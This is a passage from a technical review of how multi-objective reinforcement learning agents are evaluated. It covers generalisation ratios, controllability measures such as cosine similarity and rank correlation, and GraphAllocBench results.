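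| LunarLander | gravity, wind, engines, starting point | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | body masses, joints, friction | MORL/D, adaptive | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | body masses, friction | MORL/D, adaptive | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Humanoid | body masses, joints | MORL/D | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Super Mario Bros | stage of the game | GPI-LS | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| LavaGrid | layout, value of each goal | MORL/D | 0.37 | 0.06 |

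Every score is well below 1, but the changed environments may not explain the whole gap. The reference front can pool several specialists, so a single specialist might also score below 1. A generalist also has to spread its 3 to 10 million training steps over the whole range of environments. To measure how much generalising lowers the score, a tester would need to report each algorithm's ratio when it trains only in the test environment.

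A domain can look much harder by one ratio than by the other. Super Mario Bros looks almost hopeless by NHGR but close to LunarLander by EUGR, partly because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. An agent that gets 45% of the way up the scale on each of Mario's three objectives covers only 9% of the unit cube. Within each domain, however, the average NHGR and EUGR rank the algorithms in the same order, apart from ties. The choice of ratio therefore matters more for judging whether an agent is good enough than for choosing between these algorithms.

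A moderate score in LavaGrid doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has learned good routes. The agent has to collect three goals on an 11-by-11 grid, with a penalty for every step and another for touching lava. Teoh and colleagues mapped the squares that two agents visited in one layout, at three weightings of the penalties. A GPI-LS specialist consistently followed the best routes. The MORL/D generalist, whose algorithm had the top score of 0.37, wandered at random and came across the goals along the way. Its EUGR of 0.06 describes that behaviour better. The agent sees the whole layout at every step, so missing information can't explain the wandering.

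Teoh and colleagues also kept one Mario stage out of training. It looks like a combination of three others, but the agents' scores on it were negligible, which they take as a sign that the agents had memorised the training stages. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The best average NHGR across the test stages was only 0.12, so the agents had little skill to transfer.

Poor generalisation may have a cause specific to multi-objective methods, many of which keep an archive of undominated policies. If the archive compares returns from different environments, a policy that earned (10,5) on an easy floor will displace one that earned (4,3) on a hard floor, even if the second is the best available on the hard floor. The archive then fills with policies that do well only in easy conditions. Teoh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and MORL/D gave the most consistent results overall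 even though they list it among the methods with such archives.

Adikari and colleagues have since used three of the domains to test agents that learn their rewards from feedback.

### Beating a single-objective agent at its own reward

If a user only wants a robot to move forward, training it on several objectives might seem wasteful. To check this, Teoh and colleagues trained SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, with the same randomised environments and Hopper's usual reward:

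1.5v + 0.001c + h,

where v is forward speed, c is the control cost and h is a bonus for not falling. Several multi-objective agents earned far more of this reward than SAC in all six Hopper test environments. In many of the other domains, the leading multi-objective agents beat or matched SAC. Differences in code are an unlikely explanation, since CAPQL and both versions of MORL/D are built on SAC and use the same library.

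The scoring method is a more serious concern. The researchers sampled many solutions from each multi-objective agent, scored them all with SAC's reward and kept the highest score in each environment. To compensate, they ran SAC as many times as there were sampled solutions and kept its best result too.

Giving SAC as many attempts as the multi-objective agents stops them from winning just by having more chances to be lucky, but it doesn't make the attempts equally varied. If SAC's runs are repeats of one trained policy, they differ only by chance, whereas the multi-objective solutions are different behaviours. Picking the best solution after seeing the results amounts to tuning the agent to each test environment. The weights behind the best adaptive MORL/D episodes show how much this tuning can matter.

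| Objective | Default | Slippery | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Torso height | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Control cost | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

On the default floor, the robot leaned forward and covered more distance. On the slippery floor it stayed upright, and in the hard environment it avoided abrupt movements. SAC learned the same behaviour for all environments and failed in the worst one.

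The result supports the claim that an operator who can try out many behaviours in a new environment is better off with a multi-objective agent than with a single policy trained on the final reward. It doesn't show that a user who has to enter the weights beforehand would do better with a multi-objective agent than with SAC.

Teoh and colleagues conclude that scalar rewards limit generalisation. The experiment can't establish this, because SAC may have failed for another reason, such as being unable to identify which floor it was on. A policy that could identify the floor could lean forward or stay upright as needed while still maximising the single reward. A fairer test would choose the multi-objective agent's weights in a few trial episodes and score them on new episodes. It could also train several SAC agents with different reward coefficients, so that the single-objective side has a choice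 of behaviours too.

### Buildings with different walls and weather

In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) applied the same framework to heating and cooling. Their agents balance comfort against energy cost in simulated buildings, without information on the wall insulation or climate. The study tested only one algorithm, C-MORL, with one version trained in a single building and another trained with new insulation values in every episode. The table shows both versions' scores in five test buildings, with hypervolume in tens of millions and expected utility in thousands.

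| Measure | Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | one building | 9.35 | 9.38 | 8.49 | 9.76 | 9.27 |
| | randomised | 9.38 | 9.37 | 8.59 | 9.67 | 9.32 |
| Expected utility | one building | 9.34 | 9.33 | 9.14 | 9.47 | 9.32 |
| | randomised | 9.34 | 9.33 | 9.15 | 9.44 | 9.34 |

Randomised training made almost no difference. Both versions did worst in the third building, which the researchers interpret as a failure to generalise. In a separate test, an agent trained in a warm marine climate had an expected utility of 9,670 there and 8,710 in a warm humid climate.

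These drops are ambiguous because BEAVER reports raw scores. A poorly insulated building or a humid climate may require more energy for the same comfort, so even a specialist would score lower there. Comparing the agent with specialists trained in each building and climate, as NHGR and EUGR do, would show whether this explains the drops. EUGR would need careful interpretation, however, because BEAVER's rewards include a constant for each heating zone at every step, which would push the ratio towards 1.

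Training specialists isn't always practical. In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to design circuits that trade off power, speed and area. They would have needed a specialist for every circuit specification, so they pooled the designs from all the models they tested and used the best as the reference front. As with maximum utility loss, a model's score depends on which other models were tested.

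Randomising more widely doesn't reliably help either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared single-objective agents trained with no randomisation and with four increasing levels of it. Performance in new environments did not rise steadily with the level, because a wider range makes learning harder and gives the agent less practice in each part of it.

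Training on fewer environments may even be better. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 years of northern forest management, with carbon storage and permafrost protection as the two objectives. Each episode had a new site and new weather, and the agent could see the site's characteristics. Two preference-conditioned agents that trained on every site reached hypervolumes of 23.6 and 14.2, while a fixed rule of planting only conifers reached 21.4. A third agent, which skipped some sites during training, reached 84.3. It ranked the sites with an untrained random function and adjusted the cut-off according to its performance, so it had no prior knowledge of which sites were worth training on. But the researchers trained only one agent per method in this setting, so some of the gap could be luck.

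## The controllability experiment: does the agent respond to the weights?

A preference-conditioned network can collapse to the same behaviour whatever the weights. In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual measures can detect this. They compared a conditioned agent with two agents that do not receive the weights and so have no controllability.

### Three games and two control agents

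The experiment used three games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid. They earn rewards for eating food and for eating the corpses of other snakes, and they lose points for crashing. In a simplified MOBA (multiplayer online battle arena), a team earns rewards for gaining experience and destroying enemy towers, and it loses points when its members die.

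The conditioned agent was MOPPO, a multi-objective version of PPO whose networks take the weights as input. The first control was MOPPO trained with changing weights, but its networks didn't receive them as input. The second was ordinary PPO, which maximises the unweighted sum of the rewards.

A training run took 3 to 17 minutes on the group's own fast software, PufferMO, so they could train 30 agents, each with a different random seed, for each method in each game. They kept the best runs, judged by success in the game (such as the probability of winning) and by return at equal weights. They then ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weightings and each control for 30 batches of episodes.

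| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO, conditioned | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO, conditioned | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.783 |
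| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO, conditioned | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.716 |

The expected utility here is best-in-set. The other three measures use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the three agents.

The conditioned agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris. It also had the highest sparsity in every game, which ranked it worst on that measure because lower sparsity is supposed to be better. De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that the mainstream measures do not capture controllability.

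That is true, but PPO's lead in the MOBA game is also real. The reference point was 0.1 below the worst rescaled return on each objective, so the highest possible hypervolume was 1.1³ = 1.331, and PPO reached 1.330. To score that high, at least one of its return vectors must have come within a tenth of the range of the best value on all three objectives at once. No user could gain much by switching to the conditioned agent, and the average user would be worse off.

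The two versions of MOPPO make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the networks receive the weights as input. The conditioned version had higher hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games, though some of the gaps were tiny. So the standard measures ranked the agents correctly when they were otherwise alike, but not when the agent that ignored preferences also played better.

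PPO's advantage over the other control can't come from handling preferences better. Each of the three objectives has an average weight of one third across evenly spread weightings, so an agent that can't see the weights does best by maximising the plain sum, as PPO does. The constantly changing weights probably made learning noisier for MOPPO. The penalty for dying also complicates the MOBA comparison, because it existed only in the multi-objective version of the game.

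### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures whether the return vector v points in the same direction as the weights w:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|),

where |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. It is 1 when the returns are in exactly the same proportions as the weights, and 0 when the two vectors are at right angles.

During training, the agent in *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) picks the action with the highest product of cosine similarity and utility. In the paper's example, the weights are (0.9, 0.1), and the first objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 10. One action has estimated returns of (0.9, 1) and the other has (0.1, 10).

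| Estimated returns | Utility | Cosine similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Utility alone favours the second action, because its objective has larger numbers. The product favours the first, and a user who entered 0.9 for the first action's objective probably wanted that. But if the user's utility is the weighted sum, the second action is better and the cosine term leads the agent away from it.

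The best available returns also may not match the proportions of the weights. Basaklar and colleagues therefore train at a few key weightings first, record the direction of the returns at each, and compare later returns with directions interpolated between these. They report only hypervolume and sparsity in their main results. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, Basaklar and colleagues measured controllability by cosine similarity, as did Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*.

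Cosine similarity gives high scores even to agents that ignore preferences, so a score near 0.8 is no evidence that an agent responds to its weights. An agent that always earned equal returns on three objectives would average 0.78 over a triangular grid of weightings spaced a sixth apart. PPO scored 0.788 in the MOBA game and 0.783 in Snake, where the conditioned agent also scored 0.783.

Cosine similarity also doesn't show which objective got too much. At equal weights, (9,1) and (1,9) have the same score.

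### Rank correlation

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking each objective separately to see whether its return rises with its weight. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the weights on an objective by their ranks from lowest to highest, does the same with the returns, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

ρ = cov(R(w), R(v)) / (σ_R(w) · σ_R(v)),

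where R stands for the ranks, cov for covariance and σ for standard deviation. It runs from −1, when the return always falls as the weight rises, to 1, when it always rises.

Kendall's rank correlation compares the weightings in pairs. Let C be the number of pairs in which the higher weight has the higher return, and D the number in which it has the lower return. Then

τ = (C − D) / √(N_w · N_v),

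where N_w is the number of pairs with different weights and N_v the number with different returns. Spearman's version penalises a return more heavily the further it is out of place, while Kendall's only counts pairs in the wrong order.

The next table shows the three invented agents' scores at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 on the first objective. The matching agent's returns on that objective are 1, 1, 9 and 9, respectively.

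| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Spearman, first objective | undefined | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Kendall, first objective | undefined | 0.82 | −0.82 |

All three measures separate the matching agent from the reversed one. The sign of the rank correlations also shows that the reversed agent has its choices backwards. The correlations are undefined for the fixed agent because its returns have no order.

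The matching agent's Spearman correlation is below 1 because the agent has only two behaviours, so its returns contain ties. On a fine, even grid of weightings, the correlation would be about 0.87. Such ties are normal for an agent that maximises linear utility, because one policy often stays best over a range of weightings, as the medium truck did. A correlation somewhat below 1 therefore doesn't mean the agent has made a mistake.

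### Results for each objective

For the conditioned agent, the Spearman correlations were as follows.

| Game | Objective | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines | 0.874 |
| | dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| | rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| MOBA | gaining experience | 0.737 |
| | avoiding death | 0.520 |
| | destroying towers | 0.056 |
| Snake | avoiding death | 0.959 |
| | eating food | −0.160 |
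| | eating corpses | −0.655 |

In Tetris, the agent responded well to the weights on all three objectives. In Snake, it was excellent at avoiding death when the weight on that objective was high, but it tended to eat fewer corpses when the weight on corpses was higher. Averaging the three Snake correlations would give 0.05, which would hide both results. Aggregate scores can hide such differences too, including the ordering score in *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which averages Spearman correlations over the objectives.

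De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the design of the corpse reward. One possibility is that a high weight on corpses, which necessarily means a low weight on avoiding death, makes snakes careless, so they die before they eat much. An ideal agent would still learn to stay alive because it has to be alive to eat, but each corpse is worth only 0.01 points, which is a weak signal to learn from.

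They didn't calculate correlations for the controls, because those agents' returns don't depend on the weights. The calculation would still have given a useful benchmark. With 30 weightings and some noise in the returns, an agent that ignores the weights would get a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 19 tests out of 20. The conditioned agent's correlations for towers and food are both within that range, so on those objectives the test can't distinguish it from an agent that ignores the weights.

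The researchers also changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game. For the first 500 steps, dropping pieces and clearing lines each had a weight of one half. For the next 500, all the weight was on rotation. After a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the memory in its network, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single game lasting about a minute. Tetris also speeds up as it goes on, so a second game with unchanged weights would have helped to show how much of the change came from the new preference.

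### Must a return rise with its weight?

Rank correlation assumes that a good agent's return on an objective rises, or at least doesn't fall, when the weight on that objective rises. For an agent that maximises linear utility perfectly, this can be checked. Suppose v is the best return vector at weights w, and v′ is the best at w′. Neither user would gain by taking the other's vector:

w · v ≥ w · v′ and w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v.

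Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(w − w′) · (v − v′) ≥ 0.

With two objectives, let the first weight be higher in w than in w′. The second weight is then lower by the same amount, and the inequality reduces to

v₁ − v₁′ ≥ v₂ − v₂′.

If the first return fell, v₁ − v₁′ would be negative, and v₂ − v₂′ would have to be negative too. Then v would be worse than v′ on both objectives and couldn't be the best choice at w. So with two objectives, a perfect agent's return on an objective never falls as that objective's weight rises.

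This gives a simple test for faulty agents. For a hopping robot, Basaklar and colleagues report returns of (1778, 4971) from training on the first objective alone and (3533, 3165) from training on the second alone. The agent trained only on the first objective earned about half as much of it as the agent trained only on the second. At least one agent is therefore far from optimal, unless the paper lists the returns in the wrong order.

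With three objectives, the guarantee no longer holds for every pair of weightings. Suppose a robot with two gaits is scored on speed, energy saving and quietness. One gait returns (5, 10, 0) and the other (4, 0, 10).

| Weights | Utility of (5, 10, 0) | Utility of (4, 0, 10) | Speed of the better gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 9.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.7) | 1.5 | 8.2 | 4 |

The weight on speed rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the best choice becomes slower because the rest of the weight has moved from energy saving to quietness. In a test with only these two weightings, a perfect agent would show a correlation of −1 between the weight on speed and the speed it achieves.

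The guarantee holds again if the other weights keep a fixed ratio. The tester can then combine the other objectives into one, weighted in that ratio, and apply the two-objective proof.

This also limits how low a perfect agent's correlation can be when the weightings are spread evenly over the whole preference space. The weight on speed is then independent of how the other objectives divide the remainder. For any fixed ratio among the other weights, speed can't fall as its own weight rises, so its correlation over all the weightings can't be negative. A grid of 30 weightings meets this condition only roughly. In Snake, each snake's returns also depend on how the other snakes behave, and their behaviour presumably changes with the weights too. The −0.655 therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent hadn't learned to play well for corpses.

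### Changing one weight at a time

*One Policy, Many Styles* (October 2026) tests a simulated humanoid robot that walks in a style set by five objectives, such as arm swing and smoothness. Each test raises one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps and keeps the other weights in a fixed ratio. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of weightings in which the higher weight gives the higher return. If there are no ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation, so guessing would score about 0.5.

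Four training methods averaged between 0.79 and 0.85, but three of them scored only 0.53 to 0.61 for smoothness, barely better than guessing. Rank accuracy also handles ties poorly. It counts them as failures, so the fixed agent and the reversed agent would both score 0.

Rank accuracy ignores the size of the response, so the study also calculates the average slope of each return as its weight rises. Because the steps are equal, the intermediate returns cancel out, and the average slope is the total change in return divided by 0.9. A robot that behaved erratically in between would therefore get the same slope as one that changed smoothly, provided their returns matched at both ends.

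The study calculates the effect on the other objectives in the same way and treats a smaller effect as better. This makes sense for accidental side effects, but some effect is unavoidable when objectives conflict. For example, the matching agent can gain 8 on one objective only by losing 8 on the other.

To show that the robots respond to preferences, the study compares their hypervolumes, which range from 0.10 to 0.32, with that of an imaginary policy that ignores preferences and scores 0.5 on every objective, giving a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But a policy that ignored preferences and scored 0.8 on every objective would have a hypervolume of about 0.33, higher than any of the robots'. Training a real control, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues did, avoids guessing how well such a policy would score.

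### Keeping only the best runs

Choosing the best of 30 training runs makes a method look better than it does in a typical run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. All three methods had the same number of attempts, but the selection still favours methods whose results vary more.

The effect on the correlations is harder to predict, because the researchers selected runs for success and for returns at equal weights, not for how closely agents followed the weights. An agent that specializes in equal weights might even respond less to other preferences. The published correlations cover only the selected runs, so they don't show whether nearly all of the 30 Snake agents or only a few ate fewer corpses when the weight on eating them increased.

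The significance tests also don't show how often training would produce the relation between weights and returns, because they test it only in the selected runs. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the MOBA correlation of 0.520, but with 30 points the p-value would be about 0.003, so the calculation may have combined several selected runs.

In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid truck ten times. They made it harder to select favourable results by fixing the random seeds in advance and scoring the final version from every run. On one driving cycle, the average hypervolume was 0.16, but the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.04 to 0.30. On average, 23 of 32 preferences left the battery within its required range at the end of that cycle, but all 32 did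 in the run they presented as representative.

### Obedient agents with poor returns

An agent can follow the weights perfectly and still be of little use. Suppose an agent's returns always equal the user's weights, (w, 1 − w). Its rank correlations and cosine similarity are all 1, the highest possible, but its utility is at most 1. The fixed agent, which ignores preferences, gives every user a utility of 6. A tester therefore needs to measure realised expected utility as well as the correlations.

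High correlation also doesn't guarantee that the agent makes the trade-off the user asked for. Rownak and colleagues show how a common training step can shift it. Some methods divide each objective's learning signal by its spread s, so that no objective dominates merely because its numbers are large, and apply the weights afterwards. The agent then trains as if the weights were

w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ/sⱼ).

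With two objectives whose spreads are 1 and 4, a request for equal weights becomes (0.8, 0.2). When all the spreads differ, only requests that put the whole weight on one objective stay unchanged. If the spreads stayed constant, the distorted first weight would still rise with the requested one. An agent trained this way could therefore have a high rank correlation while giving most users the wrong compromise.

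Dividing by the spreads can help when objectives have unrelated units, but the spreads change as the policy learns, so the user can't easily correct for them. When Rownak and colleagues moved the division before the weighting in their own method, the truck's behaviour varied little with the preference, although they checked this with only one retraining run.

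## GraphAllocBench: when good coverage and obedience to preferences diverge

Jiang and colleagues built GraphAllocBench to provide problems with known solutions, which testers need to measure both how good an agent's returns are and how closely they follow the weights. The agent runs a simulated city and assigns resources to demands. How much the city produces for each demand depends on the resources assigned to it, and the objectives are functions of the amounts produced. Of the 19 problems, 16 are small, with at most five demands and five objectives, and three are large, with 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives.

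### Designing the front

In the baseline problem, the city has two demands, each with an objective of 10 log(P + 1), where P is the number of units produced for that demand. If the city can produce ten units in all, an even split scores about 17.9 on each objective, while putting everything into one demand scores 24.0 on that objective and 0 on the other. The even split is much better than the average of the two extremes, so the front is convex and linear weights can reach its middle.

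The shape of the front depends on the objective functions. If each objective is instead max(0, P − 5), the first five units add nothing. An even split of ten units then gives (0,0), and only (5,0) and (0,5) remain on the front. Other problems use spikes, steps and waves to make fronts that are non-convex or broken into separate pieces.

In the small problems, Jiang and colleagues can list every possible allocation, so they know the highest achievable hypervolume and report each agent's hypervolume as a share of it. Designed fronts also help to locate the cause of a failure. Their own agent, PCPL-PPO, a PPO agent that takes the weights as input, reaches 100% of the achievable hypervolume on the baseline but only 70%, 70% and 28% on problems 1a, 1b and 1c. These problems have the same two demands and the same links to resources as the baseline, so the harder objective functions are the likely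 cause of the drop. The five problems in group 5 are less useful for diagnosis because their links, resources and objectives are all random.

### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

PCPL-PPO doesn't maximise a weighted sum. It uses a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff), the rule described earlier that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Which shortfall is largest can change suddenly during training, and these kinks slow down gradient-based methods. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. For returns, the quantity to minimise is

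g = μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ),

where z is the ideal point and μ sets the amount of smoothing.

Suppose an agent can achieve (9,1), (4,4) or (1,9), the ideal point is (9,9) and the weights are equal.

| Return vector | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | g with μ = 1 (lower is better) | g with μ = 10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,1) or (1,9) | 5 | 4 | 4.02 | 9.13 |
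| (4,4) | 4 | 2.5 | 3.19 | 9.43 |

A weighted sum never selects (4,4), because at every weighting one of the other two scores at least 5. The smooth rule selects it when μ is 1 but not when μ is 10, since heavy smoothing makes it behave much like a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every solution on the front is the best choice for some weights once μ is small enough. Training may still miss that solution, because for difficult objectives gradient training is guaranteed only to find a point where no small change helps, which may be a local optimum.

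Even when policies may randomise, weighted sums give poor control over where on the front the agent ends up. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two actions that earn (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). For a user who puts a weight of 0.7 on the first objective, an agent maximising the weighted sum always picks the first action. Under the Chebyshev rule, it picks that action 70% of the time, or 60% if the weight is 0.6. Whether this is better depends on the user. Someone with linear utility and a weight of 0.7 gets 0.62 from the first action alone but only 0.55 from the mixture.

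The rule also needs an ideal point, which is unknown at the start of training. PCPL-PPO instead uses the best return seen so far on each objective, so its target changes during training.

### Two measures to go with hypervolume

The proportion of non-dominated solutions is the share of tested weightings at which the agent's return vector isn't dominated by any of its other return vectors. It is meant to show how much a user can rely on the result of a single request. The hypothetical agent that returned (0,0) at 99 of 101 weightings would score 2/101, or about 2%.

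The ordering score measures obedience to the weights. The tester raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps, filling in the other weights at random, and lists the agent's returns on that objective. The tester then calculates the Spearman correlation ρ between this list and the same list sorted from lowest to highest, and converts it to (1 + ρ)/2. The tester repeats this for new random draws and for every objective, then averages the results. An agent that responds at random scores about 0.5. If all the returns in a list are equal, the list scores 1.

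That last rule has a strange effect on the three invented agents. In the table, the true front is (9,1), (6,6) and (1,9), and the reference point for hypervolume is the origin, as in the benchmark.

| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of achievable hypervolume | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Proportion non-dominated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed agent comes first or joint first on all three of the benchmark's measures. It always returns the same vector, and equal vectors don't dominate each other, so its proportion of non-dominated vectors is perfect. Its ordering score is also perfect, even though it ignores the weights. A little noise in its returns would lower that score from 1 to about 0.5. Treating the score as undefined for lists of identical values would avoid this problem.

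The ordering score separates the matching agent from the reversed one and does not penalise ties. The matching agent's returns of 1, 1, 9 and 9 are already sorted, so having only two behaviours does not lower its score.

The proportion of non-dominated solutions can fall when an agent improves. If the fixed agent learned to return (7,7) at one of 100 weightings, its proportion would drop from 100% to 1%, even though the user with that weighting would be better off and the others would be unaffected.

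### Four methods over five seeds

Jiang and colleagues compared PCPL-PPO with Envelope Q-learning, PD-MORL and Pareto Set Learning on the 16 small problems. They tuned the other three methods separately for each problem and trained five agents per method, for up to a million steps each.

Pareto Set Learning gives each preference its own policy network. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the preference weights as input and outputs the policy network's parameters. Because hypernetworks are unstable on their own, training blends those parameters with a set that all preferences share. On a simulated ant, removing the blending cut hypervolume from 8.63 million to 1.39 million.

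Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and judged it only by hypervolume and sparsity. On the smallest fruit tree, all three methods tested had the same hypervolume, 6,920.58. Two had no sparsity figure, which Liu and colleagues took to mean that each had found only one policy. That is very unlikely, since one fruit would cover much less volume than a good set of them.

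On GraphAllocBench, Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on 10 of the 16 problems, against five for PCPL-PPO and one for Envelope. But PCPL-PPO had the highest proportion of non-dominated solutions on seven problems, and Pareto Set Learning on two. These two methods each had the highest ordering score on seven problems, and they tied on the baseline. The table shows four problems where the measures disagree. Problem 1c has two objectives, and 3b and 4a have five.

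| Problem | Measure | PD-MORL | Envelope | Pareto Set Learning | PCPL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c | Hypervolume share | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| | Non-dominated | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| | Ordering score | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3b | Hypervolume share | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| | Non-dominated | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| | Ordering score | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
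| 4a | Hypervolume share | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| | Non-dominated | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| | Ordering score | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 5c | Hypervolume share | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | Non-dominated | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| | Ordering score | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Problem 5c is the clearest case for using other measures alongside hypervolume. Pareto Set Learning scores less than 0.03 higher than PCPL-PPO on hypervolume, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but does far worse on the other two measures. A user who has to state a preference and accept the result would probably be better off with PCPL-PPO.

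On two of the five-objective problems, 3a and 3b, only 16% and 9% of Pareto Set Learning's solutions were non-dominated, which is consistent with its hypervolume being well below PCPL-PPO's. On 4a, another five-objective problem, only 22% of its solutions were non-dominated, even though it reached 99% of the achievable hypervolume and followed the weights closely.

This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the measure doesn't account for how much better the dominating solution is. A return that is 0.1% short on every objective counts as a failure. A result can also be dominated even if it gives the user the highest possible utility, because the agent has no reason to raise the return on an objective to which the user gives no weight. Users who give no weight to at least one objective may make up much of the test. The proportions for the two-objective problems are all multiples of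 1/65, which suggests that each of the five seeds was tested on 13 weightings, spaced a twelfth apart. With the same spacing and five objectives, 1,490 of the 1,820 weightings would leave out at least one objective.

The comparison can't show how much smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation contributes, because PCPL-PPO and Pareto Set Learning also differ in their networks and learning algorithms. PCPL-PPO has the highest hypervolume on the two hardest non-convex problems, 1c and 3b, as the theory would predict, while Pareto Set Learning was designed for weighted sums. But PCPL-PPO's lead on 1c is 0.07, and both standard deviations are above 0.2. Jiang and colleagues advise treating win counts as trends.

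### Sparse rewards and local optima

On problem 1c, every method had an ordering score above 0.9, but none reached 30% of the achievable hypervolume. Rewards that start only after a threshold can produce this pattern. In the city that can produce ten units and earns nothing for the first five of each kind, an agent might reasonably split production in proportion to the weights, so that a weight of 0.7 gets seven units. Over 11 evenly spaced weightings, its return on each objective never falls as that objective's weight rises, so its ordering score is 1. But only two of its 11 return vectors, (5,0) and (0,5), are non-dominated. At equal weights, it spends all its resources and earns nothing. The correct policy is to put all production into one objective and switch abruptly to the other at some weighting, which is difficult for a network that tends to respond smoothly to its inputs. Jiang and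 colleagues saw the same kind of waste on problem 1c, where many solutions earned nothing on one objective and less than the maximum on the other.

Sparse rewards also distort the two measures in opposite directions. If an agent never reaches the threshold for an objective, its returns on that objective are zero throughout the sweep, and the ordering score counts this constant list as perfect obedience. But a return vector with a zero on any objective adds no hypervolume, because the reference point is the origin. This may help explain how PD-MORL had the best ordering score on 3b with only 1% of the achievable hypervolume.

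Local optima are a separate difficulty. One objective in problem 1a includes a bonus that peaks at 5 when the city produces seven units for a particular demand. The bonus is about 2 at six units and stays at 0.1 for four units or fewer. An agent that produces three units gets no larger bonus for producing a fourth, so it has to find the peak by exploring. On problem 2b, whose front is in several pieces, PCPL-PPO converged to local optima and reached only 60% of the achievable hypervolume, compared with 91% for Pareto Set Learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a high proportion of non-dominated solutions with a low hypervolume can be a sign of local optima, because poor solutions needn't dominate one another.

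The number of objectives seems to matter less than their shape. With 20 objectives that all rose with production, the agent still had an ordering score of 0.89.

### A city with 100 demands

The three large problems have simple, convex objectives, so the main difficulty is size. Jiang and colleagues compared three networks for processing the state of the city. The plain network receives the whole table of allocations as one long list. The other two are graph networks, which represent demands and resources as linked nodes and pass information along the links. One graph network combines the nodes' information using averages and maximums. The other uses attention pooling, which weights each node according to the user's preference. The table shows averages over five seeds. The best achievable hypervolume is unknown, so the table gives raw values, in millions.

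| Problem | Network | Hypervolume | Non-dominated | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Plain | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
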